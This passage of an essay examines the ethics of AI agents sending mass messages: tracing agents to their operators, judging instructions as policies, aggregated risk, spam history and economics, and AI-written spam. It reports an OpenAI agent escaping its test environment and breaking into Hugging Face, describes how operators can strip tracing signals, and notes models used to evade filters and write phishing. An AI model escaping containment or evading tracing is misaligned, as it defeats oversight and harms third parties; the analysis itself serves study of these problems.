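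When many parties contribute to a harm and nobody can tell who caused which part, courts have sometimes divided the cost among them by shares. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan case about the drug DES. The victims couldn't show which company had made the doses that harmed them, so the court combined their claims and charged each manufacturer according to its share of the state's market. Kagan's objection to shares doesn't apply here, because the court used them to divide a cost, not to decide who had acted wrongly. For email, though, Sebo's 13 minutes are worth about $3.30, and collecting 8 cents from each of 40 users would cost far more than that total. Charging the platform, which could pass the cost on, would be more practical.

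### Tracing an agent to its owner

Any such charge depends on knowing whose agents sent the emails, which is difficult because nobody holds all the evidence. The recipient has the messages and the company hosting the model has the account records, but neither can match the two. Chocron and colleagues give a much more serious example from 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed that something was wrong with its test, but they established whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected. Investigators can do this for a major break-in, but nobody will do it for an email that takes 20 seconds of a professor's time.

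Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, place a unique reference code in text that the agent is about to read. To find the account behind the agent, that body then asks the hosting company to search the records from around that time for the code. If the agent answers its email, the code could go in a reply. Many of the iLands agents began by mentioning the recipient's research, so a code on the recipient's web page might also work if somebody could tell when the agent had visited.

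In tests with conversations, the method found every code when the operator wasn't trying to avoid it. But an operator can easily remove codes by having software rewrite all incoming text. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tried hiding a signal in the style of a conversation. They chose five writing habits at random from a list of 30, worked them into one side of the conversation, and counted a match if the detector found at least three. The conversations were artificial, and the results were:

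| What the operator did | Marked conversations found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Had software rephrase all incoming text | 83.1% |
| Knew the list of 30 and rewrote every habit it found | 19.2% |

Using nine habits instead of five made the signal much harder to remove. The method then found 84.7% of conversations even after the most thorough rewriting. That rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer might tolerate that, but it would be a nuisance for anyone who needed the agent to get details right.

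False matches are a bigger problem for minor harms. With five habits, 1.5% of unmarked conversations also counted as matches. If 10,000 other conversations were going on, that would be about 150 innocent accounts alongside the right one. A stricter setting reduces this to about 20, but misses a fifth of the conversations it should find. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for somebody to review. The hosting company can then warn an operator, slow the agent down, or suspend the account. Suspending the wrong account could do far more damage than the email that led to it, though a polite warning to the wrong person does little harm.

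The method doesn't work on agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, and it finds an account rather than a person. On a platform like iLands, the account might well belong to the platform, which would have to look up the user in its records. If all 40 emails led back to one user, Sebo would know that a single operator was behind them, but if they led to 40 users, he still wouldn't know whether these were 40 different people or whether any of them knew about the others.

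## One decision carried out a million times

A person who writes a million letters by hand can reconsider before each one, but an operator who tells an AI agent to email everyone who has ever published something about gardening makes only one decision. The operator may never learn that one of the emails went to a retired teacher who had written about her late husband's roses. It would be odd to judge the operator only by whether that email was wrong, because no person decided to send it.

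### Acts and policies

A *policy* is a rule that someone adopts once and applies many times. A shop that refunds small purchases without a receipt has a policy, and the manager should judge it by its results across all customers, including those who cheat, rather than by whether the last customer deserved a refund.

An operator instructs an agent before knowing who will receive its messages, and so can only consider what kinds of people might. Spending an hour thinking about who could get hurt would be excessive for one email, but over a million emails it comes to less than four thousandths of a second each. The operator therefore has much less excuse for not thinking about it than someone who quickly writes a single email.

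The comparison isn't perfect, because agents also make their own choices. Valdris, the iLands agent, read one site's rules and decided not to write. A user who says only "make something and sell it" has adopted a policy of letting the model decide, so much of what the agent does then depends on the model's developer and the platform.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls the question of whom an artificial agent acts for the moral proxy problem. It might act for its user, who would otherwise have faced the individual choice, or for somebody who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or a regulator. The difference matters when there is risk. In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks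 a human coordinator who faces this choice once may reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But a designer who settles a hundred such choices at once would save 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue and 150 on average by always choosing the risky one, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always choosing the certain rescue therefore looks unreasonable as a policy for the designer, even if it is a reasonable choice for the coordinator.

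### What if everyone did that?

Long before software agents existed, philosophers tested individual acts by imagining them as policies for everybody. Kant argued that you should act only on a principle you could also want to be a universal law. In his best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan would fail. Other principles could be universal laws, but nobody could reasonably want them to be. Kant thought never helping anyone was one of these, since everybody needs help sometimes.

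An agent that feigns personal interest in a stranger's work to get its offer read is in the first position, because if every sender did this, readers would stop taking such remarks as a sign of interest. An honest, clearly labelled offer is in the second. Everyone's agents could send such offers, but an operator who also needs a usable inbox could hardly want them to.

Rule consequentialists ask instead which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them, counting the trouble of teaching and enforcing them. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks one of those rules. Rule consequentialists would compare worlds in which agents write to strangers freely, within limits, or not at all. Some cap would probably be better than a complete ban, because it would keep many of the useful contacts.

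People usually answer "what if everyone did that?" by saying that everyone won't. In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, a bombardier who wants to stop flying missions is asked to suppose that everyone felt that way. He replies that he would then be a fool to feel any differently. Someone who writes one letter can fairly say that a million other people won't copy her.

An operator's instruction will actually produce a million messages, so the operator can ask what effects they will have without imagining a hypothetical case. A designer has even more control. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that if owners of self-driving cars could choose their cars' ethics settings, each might choose a selfish one even though all of them would prefer that every car had an altruistic one. A designer who gives every car the same setting has made something very like a universal law.

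But one operator acting at scale is still different from everyone acting the same way. If an operator's agent writes once to each of a million people, each person loses 20 seconds. If 1,000 operators did the same, each person would lose more than five and a half hours. The operator can truthfully answer that the other 999 have no such plans, so the universal case remains as hypothetical as it was for Kant.

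The result of asking "what if everyone did that?" also depends on how we describe the act. "Writing to strangers" includes job applications and fan mail. "Emailing a man called Jeff about street-view maps on a Wednesday" would do very little harm to most people even if everybody did it. Under some descriptions, even innocent conduct fails the test. If everyone became a dentist, for example, nobody would grow food.

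An agent's written instructions make it harder to invent a convenient description of its conduct afterwards. But they leave open whether to test one agent's instructions, those of all its operator's agents, or the design of the whole platform. If 40 agents each have the modest-sounding instruction "Write once to whoever is most likely to be interested", they could all write to Jeff Sebo. A fair description should at least include what the operator could have foreseen about how many messages would be sent and to whom.

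### One message in 100,000

Even when nearly every message is harmless, a policy of sending a great many can be dangerous. Suppose that one message in 100,000 does serious harm to a vulnerable reader. For example, the agent's cheerful remark about the roses might reach the teacher when she is already close to a breakdown. If the messages do harm independently of one another, the risk grows as follows:

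| Messages sent | Expected number of serious harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Somebody who sends one message can reasonably ignore this risk. Somebody who sends a million should expect to hurt about ten people badly.

An average can hide rare but serious harms. Suppose a serious harm is as bad as losing $50,000, and the 20 seconds of reading cost 8 cents. The average harm per message is then 58 cents, which most people would call minor, but almost all of the million readers lose 8 cents and about ten lose $50,000.

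Those ten harms are serious, so even someone who refuses to add up lost seconds cannot dismiss them. They also make it harder to defend the sender who emailed ten million strangers to raise money for a life-saving operation, since at this rate the mailing would badly hurt about 100 of them.

The rate is invented, and at a lower rate of one in 100 million, a million messages would have only a 1% chance of seriously hurting anyone. An operator can't easily find out the true rate. A trial of 1,000 messages would produce no serious harm 99% of the time even if the true rate were one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, the operator would need about 300,000 messages in a row with no serious harm, and would have to hear about any harm that did occur.

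### Before the harm and after it

Contractualists like Scanlon disagree about how to justify conduct to each person when it will seriously harm somebody but nobody knows whom. On the *ex ante* view, we look at each person's prospects beforehand, so each person's objection is to a small risk of harm, such as one in 100,000. On the *ex post* view, we look at the harm that someone will actually suffer, and that person's objection has its full strength however unlikely they were to be the victim.

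In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon took the ex post view. He thought a low probability of harm affects how much care we have to take, but doesn't weaken the complaint of whoever gets hurt. He has since moved away from this position. Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015).

For an ordinary advertisement, the two views will often agree. Even if the operator gains 25 cents per email on average, each reader faces an expected loss of 58 cents with nothing in return, and can object to that beforehand.

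Suppose an agent tells a million people that they are owed a $5 refund, and one in 100,000 of them, already desperate about money, panics on seeing the message and comes to serious harm. Each reader has an expected gain of $4.42, so the ex ante view permits sending it. On the ex post view, sending it looks wrong, because ten people will each have a complaint worth $50,000 and nobody else has more than $5 at stake.

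Frick's main example has the same structure. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if we use the second vaccine, and a death is much worse than a limp, so the ex post view seems to require the first. Frick argues for the second because it is the better prospect for every child, and we could truthfully tell each of them so.

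The ex post view also threatens a lot of ordinary life. Planes occasionally fall on people who never fly. If we had to set each such death against one passenger's convenience, it's hard to see how anyone could justify air travel. (Scanlon's emphasis on taking care was partly a way to avoid this conclusion.)

On the other side, the ten readers will suffer just as much even though nobody could name them in advance. If the operator had a list of their names, sending them the message would plainly be wrong. Defenders of the ex post view ask why the operator's ignorance should make their complaints 100,000 times weaker.

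Oddly, scale also makes no difference on the ex ante view. Each reader faces a one in 100,000 risk whether the agent writes to ten people or ten million, so each has the same objection in both cases. The ex post view handles scale better, because a million messages will almost certainly have a victim, while a single message probably won't. But this depends on judging the million messages together, as one policy. If we judged them one at a time, each would probably be harmless, and we would have no ex post objection until someone had already been harmed.

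In the refund case, the ex ante view seems better to me only while the operator can't tell who is at risk. Frick discusses a lottery that picks a few people for fatal medical experiments that would benefit everyone else. Everybody might have better prospects with the lottery than without it, but once it has picked someone, we would have to force a known person to die. Frick argues that we must be able to justify each step to everyone at the time we take it, and we couldn't justify that last step.

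This matters for agents that research people before writing to them. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 has publicly described being in a crisis, that these people have a one in 100 chance of serious harm, and that everyone else is safe. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. But the agent has read what these people wrote, so their risk is no longer small, and the low average doesn't justify exposing them to it. Leaving them out would prevent all ten expected harms and shorten the mailing list by only 0.1 percent.

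Thoma sets aside how risks are distributed among people, but the ex ante view fits the rescue example well. Someone who doesn't know which accident they might be in is more likely to survive if the centre always gambles, so they can endorse the designer's policy for their own sake, without adding up anyone else's chances.

### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

In the calculation, Thoma assumes that the hundred rescues are independent, so bad luck in one doesn't change the chance of bad luck in the next. Copies of one AI model often won't fail independently, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

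Suppose a company hires 1,000 clerks to write 1,000 letters each. Each clerk has a one in 1,000 chance of being careless, and a careless clerk's letters do serious harm to one reader in 100. On average there will be one careless clerk, who hurts ten people. If the company instead has 1,000 copies of a single model write the letters, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being careless in the same way, the average is still ten people hurt. But now there is a 99.9% chance that nobody gets hurt and a 0.1% chance that about 10,000 people do.

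So the average stays the same, but the worst case becomes far worse. The same is true of the rescue centre if the 50% chance of success reflects doubt about whether the software works for that kind of accident at all. A policy of always gambling will then save either 300 people or nobody. The designer can no longer rely on a hundred separate gambles to average out, so preferring the certain rescues looks reasonable again.

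Shared errors are at least easier to find. If the careless model first wrote only 500 letters, the chance that at least one did serious harm would be more than 99%. About five people would be hurt instead of 10,000, and the company could then correct every copy at once, which it could never do with clerks. But this would work only if the company started slowly and injured readers could reach somebody who would listen.

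Real copies fall between these extremes. They work from different instructions, see different information, and usually have some randomness in what they write. But if one copy treats a polite question as exempt from a site's ban on automated messages, other copies in the same situation are quite likely to do the same. For a model, the question "what if everyone did that?" is therefore partly about what its other copies will actually do.

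### What the developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, states that because many people send Claude the same kinds of message, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The document suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending a message and ask what response would be best for all of them.

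If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic thinks other tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Some tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. Anthropic also says that treating responses as policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

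The guidance on honesty in *Claude's Constitution* is closer to the subject of minor harms. Claude shouldn't tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying you love a present that you dislike. *Claude's Constitution* gives several reasons, including that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. Another is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems kind on one occasion could badly damage trust later. The document is similarly wary of Claude nudging people towards its own opinions, which could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

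The exercise of imagining 1,000 users who each ask once works less well for spam, because a spammer is one person who asks many times, and each request for a polite email is harmless. It would be more useful to imagine the same user making the request 1,000 times and consider the strangers who get the emails. Anthropic lists the number of people affected as one factor that makes a harm weightier, but a copy of Claude that writes one email may have no way of knowing how many others will be sent. Anthropic accepts that Claude isn't the only safeguard, and expects operators and the company itself to have their own.

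OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new arrangement around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. If a million repetitions are foreseeable, the model should presumably account for them, though again it may only have information about its own.

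Under the changes that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. They also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the work, so a model limited to one email would not be allowed to ask 39 other agents to send one each. However, OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this but notes that it may make little practical difference. The change seems awkward when the side effects fall on strangers, because it lets users waive a protection that other people need.

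### Condemning a harmless letter

One objection to judging policies is that it condemns acts that hurt nobody. If a million emails like the one JayJay received would be too many, was it wrong to send him that one?

We should judge an act by the policy it belongs to. The retired engineer's policy is to write 50 letters and stop. A million such letters would be a nuisance, but that doesn't count against her, just as it doesn't count against a dentist that nobody would farm if everyone were a dentist. The same goes for an operator who caps an agent at 50 emails. If there is no cap and the agent would have gone on to send a million, the email belongs to a different policy, even though JayJay would see the same words.

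Suppose an operator starts a reckless mailing to a million people and the program crashes after one harmless email. The operator acted wrongly by starting it, much as a drunk driver does even if he gets home safely. But the one recipient has lost 20 seconds and shouldn't expect compensation for what might have happened to everybody else.

The objection is harder to answer when a policy stops an innocent person from getting something they want. A chemistry teacher might ask Claude an honest question and get a refusal because one user in a million would misuse the answer. Refusing this particular request prevents no harm. The teacher bears the burden for other people's safety, so the refusal is fair only if the danger is serious enough to justify it. Anthropic wants Claude to decline such requests without judgment and acknowledge that the user probably means no harm, which is more polite but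 still leaves the teacher without an answer.

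## How spam came to be judged by its quantity

Long before AI developers thought of a model's answers as policies, network operators had to decide what was wrong with a message that hardly anyone would mind receiving once. Users complained about unwanted advertising as early as 1978, but at first they mostly objected to its purpose. By the mid-1990s, many objected to the number of copies sent, whatever the message's purpose.

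### An advertisement on ARPANET

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, wanted to invite people on the American west coast to see its new machines. ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, had a printed directory of its users. As Templeton recounts in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, Thuerk had someone type in the west-coast addresses. The mail program accepted only 320 of them, so the rest spilled into the text of the message. Columbia Journalism Review's *And that's the way it was* (2013) gives the number of recipients as 393.

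The agency that ran ARPANET called the message a "flagrant violation" because the network was for official government business only. The rule applied to a message's purpose, regardless of how many people received it, so an advertisement to just one of the 393 recipients would also have broken it.

Users had other objections. Jake Feinler, who passed on the agency's complaint, thought advertising was unfair to companies without access to the network. Mark Crispin disliked bulk advertising but would have welcomed a message from DEC with more technical detail and less of a sales pitch. Richard Stallman, a programmer who later became famous for campaigning for free software, hadn't received the message and at first thought that such uses of the network did very little harm. Then somebody forwarded him a copy, with its hundreds of addresses at the top. He took this back and wrote that nobody should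 be allowed to send a message with a header that long, whatever it was about.

Stallman may have been half joking, but his was the only one of these complaints that ignored the content. Another complaint came from a user at the University of Utah, who said the message had shut down his computer system. Thuerk says that only three copies went there and the disks happened to be nearly full. This is a small, real example of what Kagan had in mind, an act that does a lot of harm because it happens to cross a threshold.

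Templeton reports that little spam followed for many years because people had learned the rule. But ARPANET had an agency in charge that could telephone the sender's boss.

### A green card in every newsgroup

Usenet was a decentralised network of discussion boards, called newsgroups, that passed messages from server to server, and nobody was in charge of it. According to the Internet Society (2017), the first large-scale spam on Usenet came in January 1994, when a message titled "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" went to every newsgroup. An early guide to the internet, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, says that the sender, a system administrator at a small college, took the recent Los Angeles earthquake as proof that Jesus was coming.

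That April, husband-and-wife lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised a $99 service for people entering the US government's green card lottery. They hired a programmer to write a script, which posted the advertisement to 5,500 newsgroups, according to Techdirt.

Usenet let people cross-post one message to several groups, so a reader who followed all of them saw it only once. History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"* explains that the lawyers' advertisement instead went out as a separate copy for each group. Someone who followed ten groups therefore saw it ten times, including in groups about programming.

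So many people complained to the lawyers' internet provider that its mail servers crashed repeatedly over the next two days, and the provider closed the lawyers' account. Most of the complaints were presumably short and justified, but together they brought down a service that other customers were using.

The two messages of 1994 had almost nothing in common except the number of places they appeared, so a single rule against both couldn't be based on selling or preaching. The word "spam" also refers to repetition. It comes from a Monty Python sketch set in a restaurant where nearly every dish contains Spam, a tinned meat, and a group of Vikings keep singing its name.

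### The Breidbart Index

Usenet authors could delete their own messages by sending a cancel request. Volunteers learned to send these requests for other people's messages, so they needed to agree on when this was acceptable. Among those who defined spam solely by quantity, the usual threshold was about 20 copies, according to the *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (Southwick, 1996). Skirvin's *FAQ* (2009), a guide to the thresholds that dates from the 1990s, is even more explicit that content was irrelevant. Volunteers would cancel an advertisement, abuse or an appeal for a good cause based on "how many times it was said and not what was said".

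Because people could combine separate copies with cross-posting, Seth Breidbart devised a formula that covers both. For each copy, take the square root of the number of newsgroups it went to, then add up the results:

Breidbart Index = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, and n₁ is the number of groups that received the first copy. Volunteers could cancel the messages if the index reached 20 within 45 days. The table shows four ways of reaching 36 groups.

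| Copies | Groups per copy | Breidbart Index | Cancelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 × 6 = 6 | No |
| 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 | No |
| 9 | 4 | 9 × 2 = 18 | No |
| 36 | 1 | 36 × 1 = 36 | Yes |

Because of the square root, adding a group to a cross-posted message raises the score less than posting another copy does, which makes sense because many readers wouldn't see the cross-posted message again. A single message would have had to go to 400 groups to reach the threshold of 20, and Usenet software didn't allow that. The lawyers' 5,500 separate copies would have scored 5,500, or 275 times the threshold.

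The volunteers mostly ignored intentions when cancelling messages. The University of Toronto's *A FAQ on our Likely new Usenet spam notices* warned users that cancellers didn't care whether the extra copies were deliberate, accidental or caused by a bug. This seems fair, because cancelling a message removes a nuisance without punishing anybody. But according to the Jargon File's *Breidbart Index*, volunteers would often reset the count afterwards for somebody who convinced them that the extra copies had been an accident or wouldn't happen again.

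Counting copies also limited the volunteers' own power. They were deleting other people's messages without permission, and Southwick writes that deleting anything other than agreed spam caused outrage, "as it should". Any server could also opt out and keep the messages. People who disagreed about religion and advertising could accept the rule because no volunteer had to decide which messages deserved readers. This is good evidence that a community can reasonably treat quantity itself as the wrong, at least where its members share a space and don't trust anyone to judge what others say in it.

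### Where to draw the line

There was no special reason to choose 20 copies instead of 19 or 21, but as with the self-torturer's dial, there had to be a stopping point. With a fixed number, everyone at least knows the limit in advance, and anybody can check the count.

A published threshold also shows people how much they can get away with. Cancelmoose, the pseudonym of a leading spam canceller, refused to name a number because people would just post one copy fewer. Southwick answered that the threshold was only approximate and would drop sharply after a couple of 19-copy postings.

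The length of the time window also affects whether a limit catches sudden bursts or slow, persistent posting. Rahul Dhesi, another pioneer of cancelling, preferred a limit of five copies in ten days. Someone who posted 19 copies in an afternoon would break Dhesi's rule but not the usual one. Someone who posted five copies every eleven days would keep to Dhesi's rule but break the usual one by reaching 25 copies within 45 days.

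American criminal law counts commercial emails over three periods. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011) applies to anyone who sends more than 100 in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. A sender who stays within all three limits can send 100 emails on one day but can't average more than about 27 a day over a year.

However, these limits matter only if the sender has also done something deceptive or broken into a computer, for example by faking the origin of the emails. A company that honestly sends a million advertisements under its own name doesn't commit this offence. Quantity is a condition for the crime and a reason for a heavier sentence, but isn't the wrong itself. The maximum sentence also rises if the losses to "one or more persons" total $5,000 in a year, so the law adds different people's losses together.

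Gmail's rules are closer to Usenet's, because they apply to honest senders too. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more emails to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender that reaches that number once keeps the status permanently.

| Rule | What counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | Copies of a message, with less weight for cross-posting | Index of 20 in 45 days | Volunteers may cancel every copy |
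| US criminal law | Commercial emails sent through deception or a break-in | Over 100 a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 a year | Up to one year in prison |
| US criminal law, heavier penalty | The same emails | Over 2,500 a day, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 a year | Up to three years in prison |
| Gmail | Emails from one main domain to personal accounts | About 5,000 in 24 hours | Stricter proof of identity and an easy way to unsubscribe |

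Bulk senders may send as much as before, but they take on extra duties. This is sensible, since many people want their newsletters and volume alone doesn't show which mailings are unwelcome.

Google also looks at the share of a sender's emails that users report as spam, which should stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. This share doesn't depend on how many emails someone sends, so a sender who gets 900 complaints from a million emails meets the standard, while one who gets three from 1,000 does not. Since November 2025, Google has enforced its requirements more strictly, including by rejecting some emails outright.

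### Dividing a mailing among senders

People can get around a limit on each sender by using more senders, so Usenet's volunteers counted copies of a message regardless of who had posted them. A chain letter called "Make Money Fast" passed the threshold early on through posts by many different people, and after that volunteers could cancel any new copy. Someone posting it for the first time had added almost nothing to the total, but being treated as part of the group was little hardship because they lost only one post.

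Skirvin's definition also counts messages as copies if they differ only by small changes made for each group, or if they advertise the same service.

The American law combines emails sent from several accounts if the sender registered at least five of them under a false identity. It also sets a longer maximum sentence for somebody who organises three or more other people. Gmail adds up all the emails from one main domain and its subdomains. A sender with ten unrelated domains could still send almost 50,000 emails a day without counting as a bulk sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines* mention a second limit on each IP address, shared by everyone who sends from it, so this sender would probably need several IP addresses too.

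None of these rules counts how many emails one person gets from unconnected strangers. If 40 people each write honestly to the same professor, each is far below every threshold. If their agents all send from one platform's domain, as agents on a service like iLands might, Gmail would add up the platform's emails, but it would treat 40 emails to one professor the same as 40 emails to 40 people. Usenet's method wouldn't help the professor much either, because the agents may all be offering different things.

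### Twelve million emails for one sale

Spammers have to send email in bulk because hardly anyone who receives it buys anything. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and other computer scientists measured how few people do. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to an imitation pharmacy website. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but got an error message when they tried to check out.

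In 26 days, nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in total. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million emails, and less than $8 for every million. The advertiser imagined earlier, who sold something to one reader in 100,000, had a success rate 125 times higher, although most of Storm's emails never reached an inbox.

At that rate, someone sending 5,000 emails a day would wait almost seven years for a sale. The business works only at a much larger volume, so a limit on quantity would end it even if nobody objected to the product.

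### A hundred dollars for every dollar

In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and that spammers and the merchants they advertised had revenue of about $200 million a year worldwide. They based the revenue figure on the work of researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations. The *externality ratio* of an activity is the cost it imposes on others divided by what the people doing it gain. For spam, these estimates give a ratio of about 100 to 1.

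The economist Joshua Gans discusses the calculation in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* About $14 billion of the cost was users' time, and $6.5 billion was technology to defend against spam. The time estimate assumes that users spent five seconds dealing with each spam email that got past a filter. At $25 an hour, that is about 3.5 cents per email.

Gans puts the number of these emails at 900,000 a day, but that would cost only $11 million a year. Gans presumably meant 900 million, which would cost $11.4 billion. The remaining time may have gone on searching for real emails that filters had caught by mistake. Rao counted this search as a cost in an interview for *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012), a report by the news programme Marketplace.

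Gans doubts the five seconds. His own quick survey of other people suggested one second, which cuts the cost of time to $2.8 billion. He is also unsure about the cost of defence, because what businesses pay for protection is income for security companies. The ratio is quite sensitive to these choices:

| Assumption | Cost of time | Cost of defence | Ratio to $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds per email | $14 billion | $6.5 billion | 103 |
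| One second per email | $2.8 billion | $6.5 billion | 47 |
| One second, ignoring defence | $2.8 billion | None | 14 |

At least some of the cost of defence should be counted, since the people who write filters could have been doing other work. The ratio may also be too low because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue, which leaves out the harm to readers elsewhere, and because it counts revenue instead of profit, which overstates what the spammers gained.

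Rao told Marketplace that car thieves gain about $1 for every $25 they cost society. In their working paper, Reiley and Rao put spam's ratio of social cost to private gain at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution. Under the lowest estimate in the table, spam would be less wasteful than car theft but still far more wasteful than driving, so the comparison with driving seems much more reliable.

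Even if spam costs others more per dollar of revenue than car theft does, a spammer hasn't behaved worse than a car thief. The thief takes thousands of dollars from one person, while the spammer takes a few cents' worth of time from each recipient. The ratio of cost to revenue is more useful for deciding how much of a burden others may have to bear to prevent an activity. If stopping $1 of spam revenue saves everyone else $100, even a fairly burdensome measure could be worthwhile.

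But the ratio is an average, and much of the cost would remain if one spammer gave up, because companies would still need their filters. The ratio also can't show how many emails are too many. If a billion emails cost readers 100 times what they earn the sender, the average email does too. The Usenet volunteers were concerned with the total, which the ratio leaves out.

### What stopped most of the spam

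Rao and Reiley estimated that without investment in filters, people would have received 100 times as much spam, which means filters were blocking about 99% of it. At that volume, spam would in theory have cost over $1 trillion a year, though in practice most people would have stopped using email. Patrick Peterson, an anti-spam consultant, told Marketplace in 2012 that arrests and seizures of servers had also helped, leading to the first year-on-year fall in spam.

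Moral disapproval did much less to stop spam. Readers had largely agreed since 1994 that mass unsolicited advertising was wrong. This gave volunteers and email providers the confidence to delete it, but spammers carried on for as long as it paid. Thuerk stopped after one message because he had a boss and a reputation within a small community, but someone who sends spam through hijacked computers doesn't have to worry about either.

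The need for filters also means the cost never goes away. Gans suggests treating the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of an email system that lets strangers write to one another. He wonders whether it is worth paying, or whether people would rather hear only from a closed group.

### Spam that a model wrote

Spammers now use AI to get past filters. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues used three methods to detect AI-written text in hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had caught. They tested the methods on emails from before the release of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. By a conservative estimate, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025 and 14% of the emails that impersonated a colleague or business partner to defraud a company. Both shares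 had been rising steadily, so they are probably higher now.

These are shares of the spam that Barracuda caught, so they don't show whether the total grew or how much AI-written spam got through. They also don't show that spam has become more sophisticated. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao told Wang (2025) that attackers mainly used AI to correct mistakes, and the emails still relied on old tactics such as urgency. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* quotes him as saying that attackers also used AI to evade filters.

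A spammer can evade filters that count identical messages by having a model write many versions of the same email. The University of Toronto's Usenet filter looked for articles with identical text, so changing the subject line didn't fool it, but rewording the whole article would have. Under Skirvin's definition, the reworded versions would still be copies because they advertise the same service, but a person or another model would have to understand the text to recognize that.

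Models also make it easier to write to each person individually. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared ways of writing phishing emails, which trick people into actions such as clicking a harmful link. The AI model GPT alone did less well than people who followed a specialised set of rules. Combining GPT with those rules worked at least as well as the manual method and took much less time and knowledge. The models of 2023 were far weaker than current ones.

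Cheaper writing changes which emails are worth sending. In *Spamalytics* the average order was about $98. The table assumes that a sender only has to earn back the cost of writing, and that each reader loses 20 seconds, worth 8.3 cents. It uses the earlier estimates of $5 for an email that a person writes and 23 cents for one from an iLands agent, along with an invented future cost of a tenth of a cent.

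| Cost of one tailored email | Sales needed to break even | Readers' loss for each dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 20 | 2 cents |
| 23 cents | 1 in 426 | 36 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 1 in 98,000 | $83 |

When an email costs $5 to write, a sender who annoys too many people for each sale loses money and has to stop. When it costs a tenth of a cent, the sender can stay in business while costing readers $83 for every dollar of sales, even if each email is honest and polite. That ratio is close to Rao and Reiley's for ordinary spam.

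Models can also help with filtering. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* tested whether they could recognise the phishing emails. When the question gave no hint of a problem, Anthropic's model Claude detected the bad intent in only 25% of the emails that GPT had written, but when asked how suspicious each email was, it recognised all of them. The sample was too small to prove much, and phishing always involves a deception that a careful reader might find, while an honest offer from a stranger, as in the fifty letters, may contain none.

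## AI agents and channels that are open to everyone

Email providers can filter out most spam before anyone sees it. This is harder for a software project that asks the public to report faults, because it wants to hear from strangers and worthless reports can look just like valuable ones. The project needs an *open channel*, a means of contact that anyone may use without permission, such as an inbox, a comment form or a code repository. When too many messages arrive, the people in charge may close the channel or leave most messages unread. This harms anyone with something useful to send, even if they never received an unwanted message themselves.

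### Ten useful submissions

Suppose a volunteer can review 20 submissions a week. Ten useful ones arrive, and the volunteer reads them all. Then other people start sending poor submissions that look the same at first glance. Once more than 20 arrive in a week, the volunteer has to pick 20 at random.

| Poor submissions | All submissions | Useful ones the volunteer reads, on average |
|---|---|---|
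| 0 | 10 | 10 |
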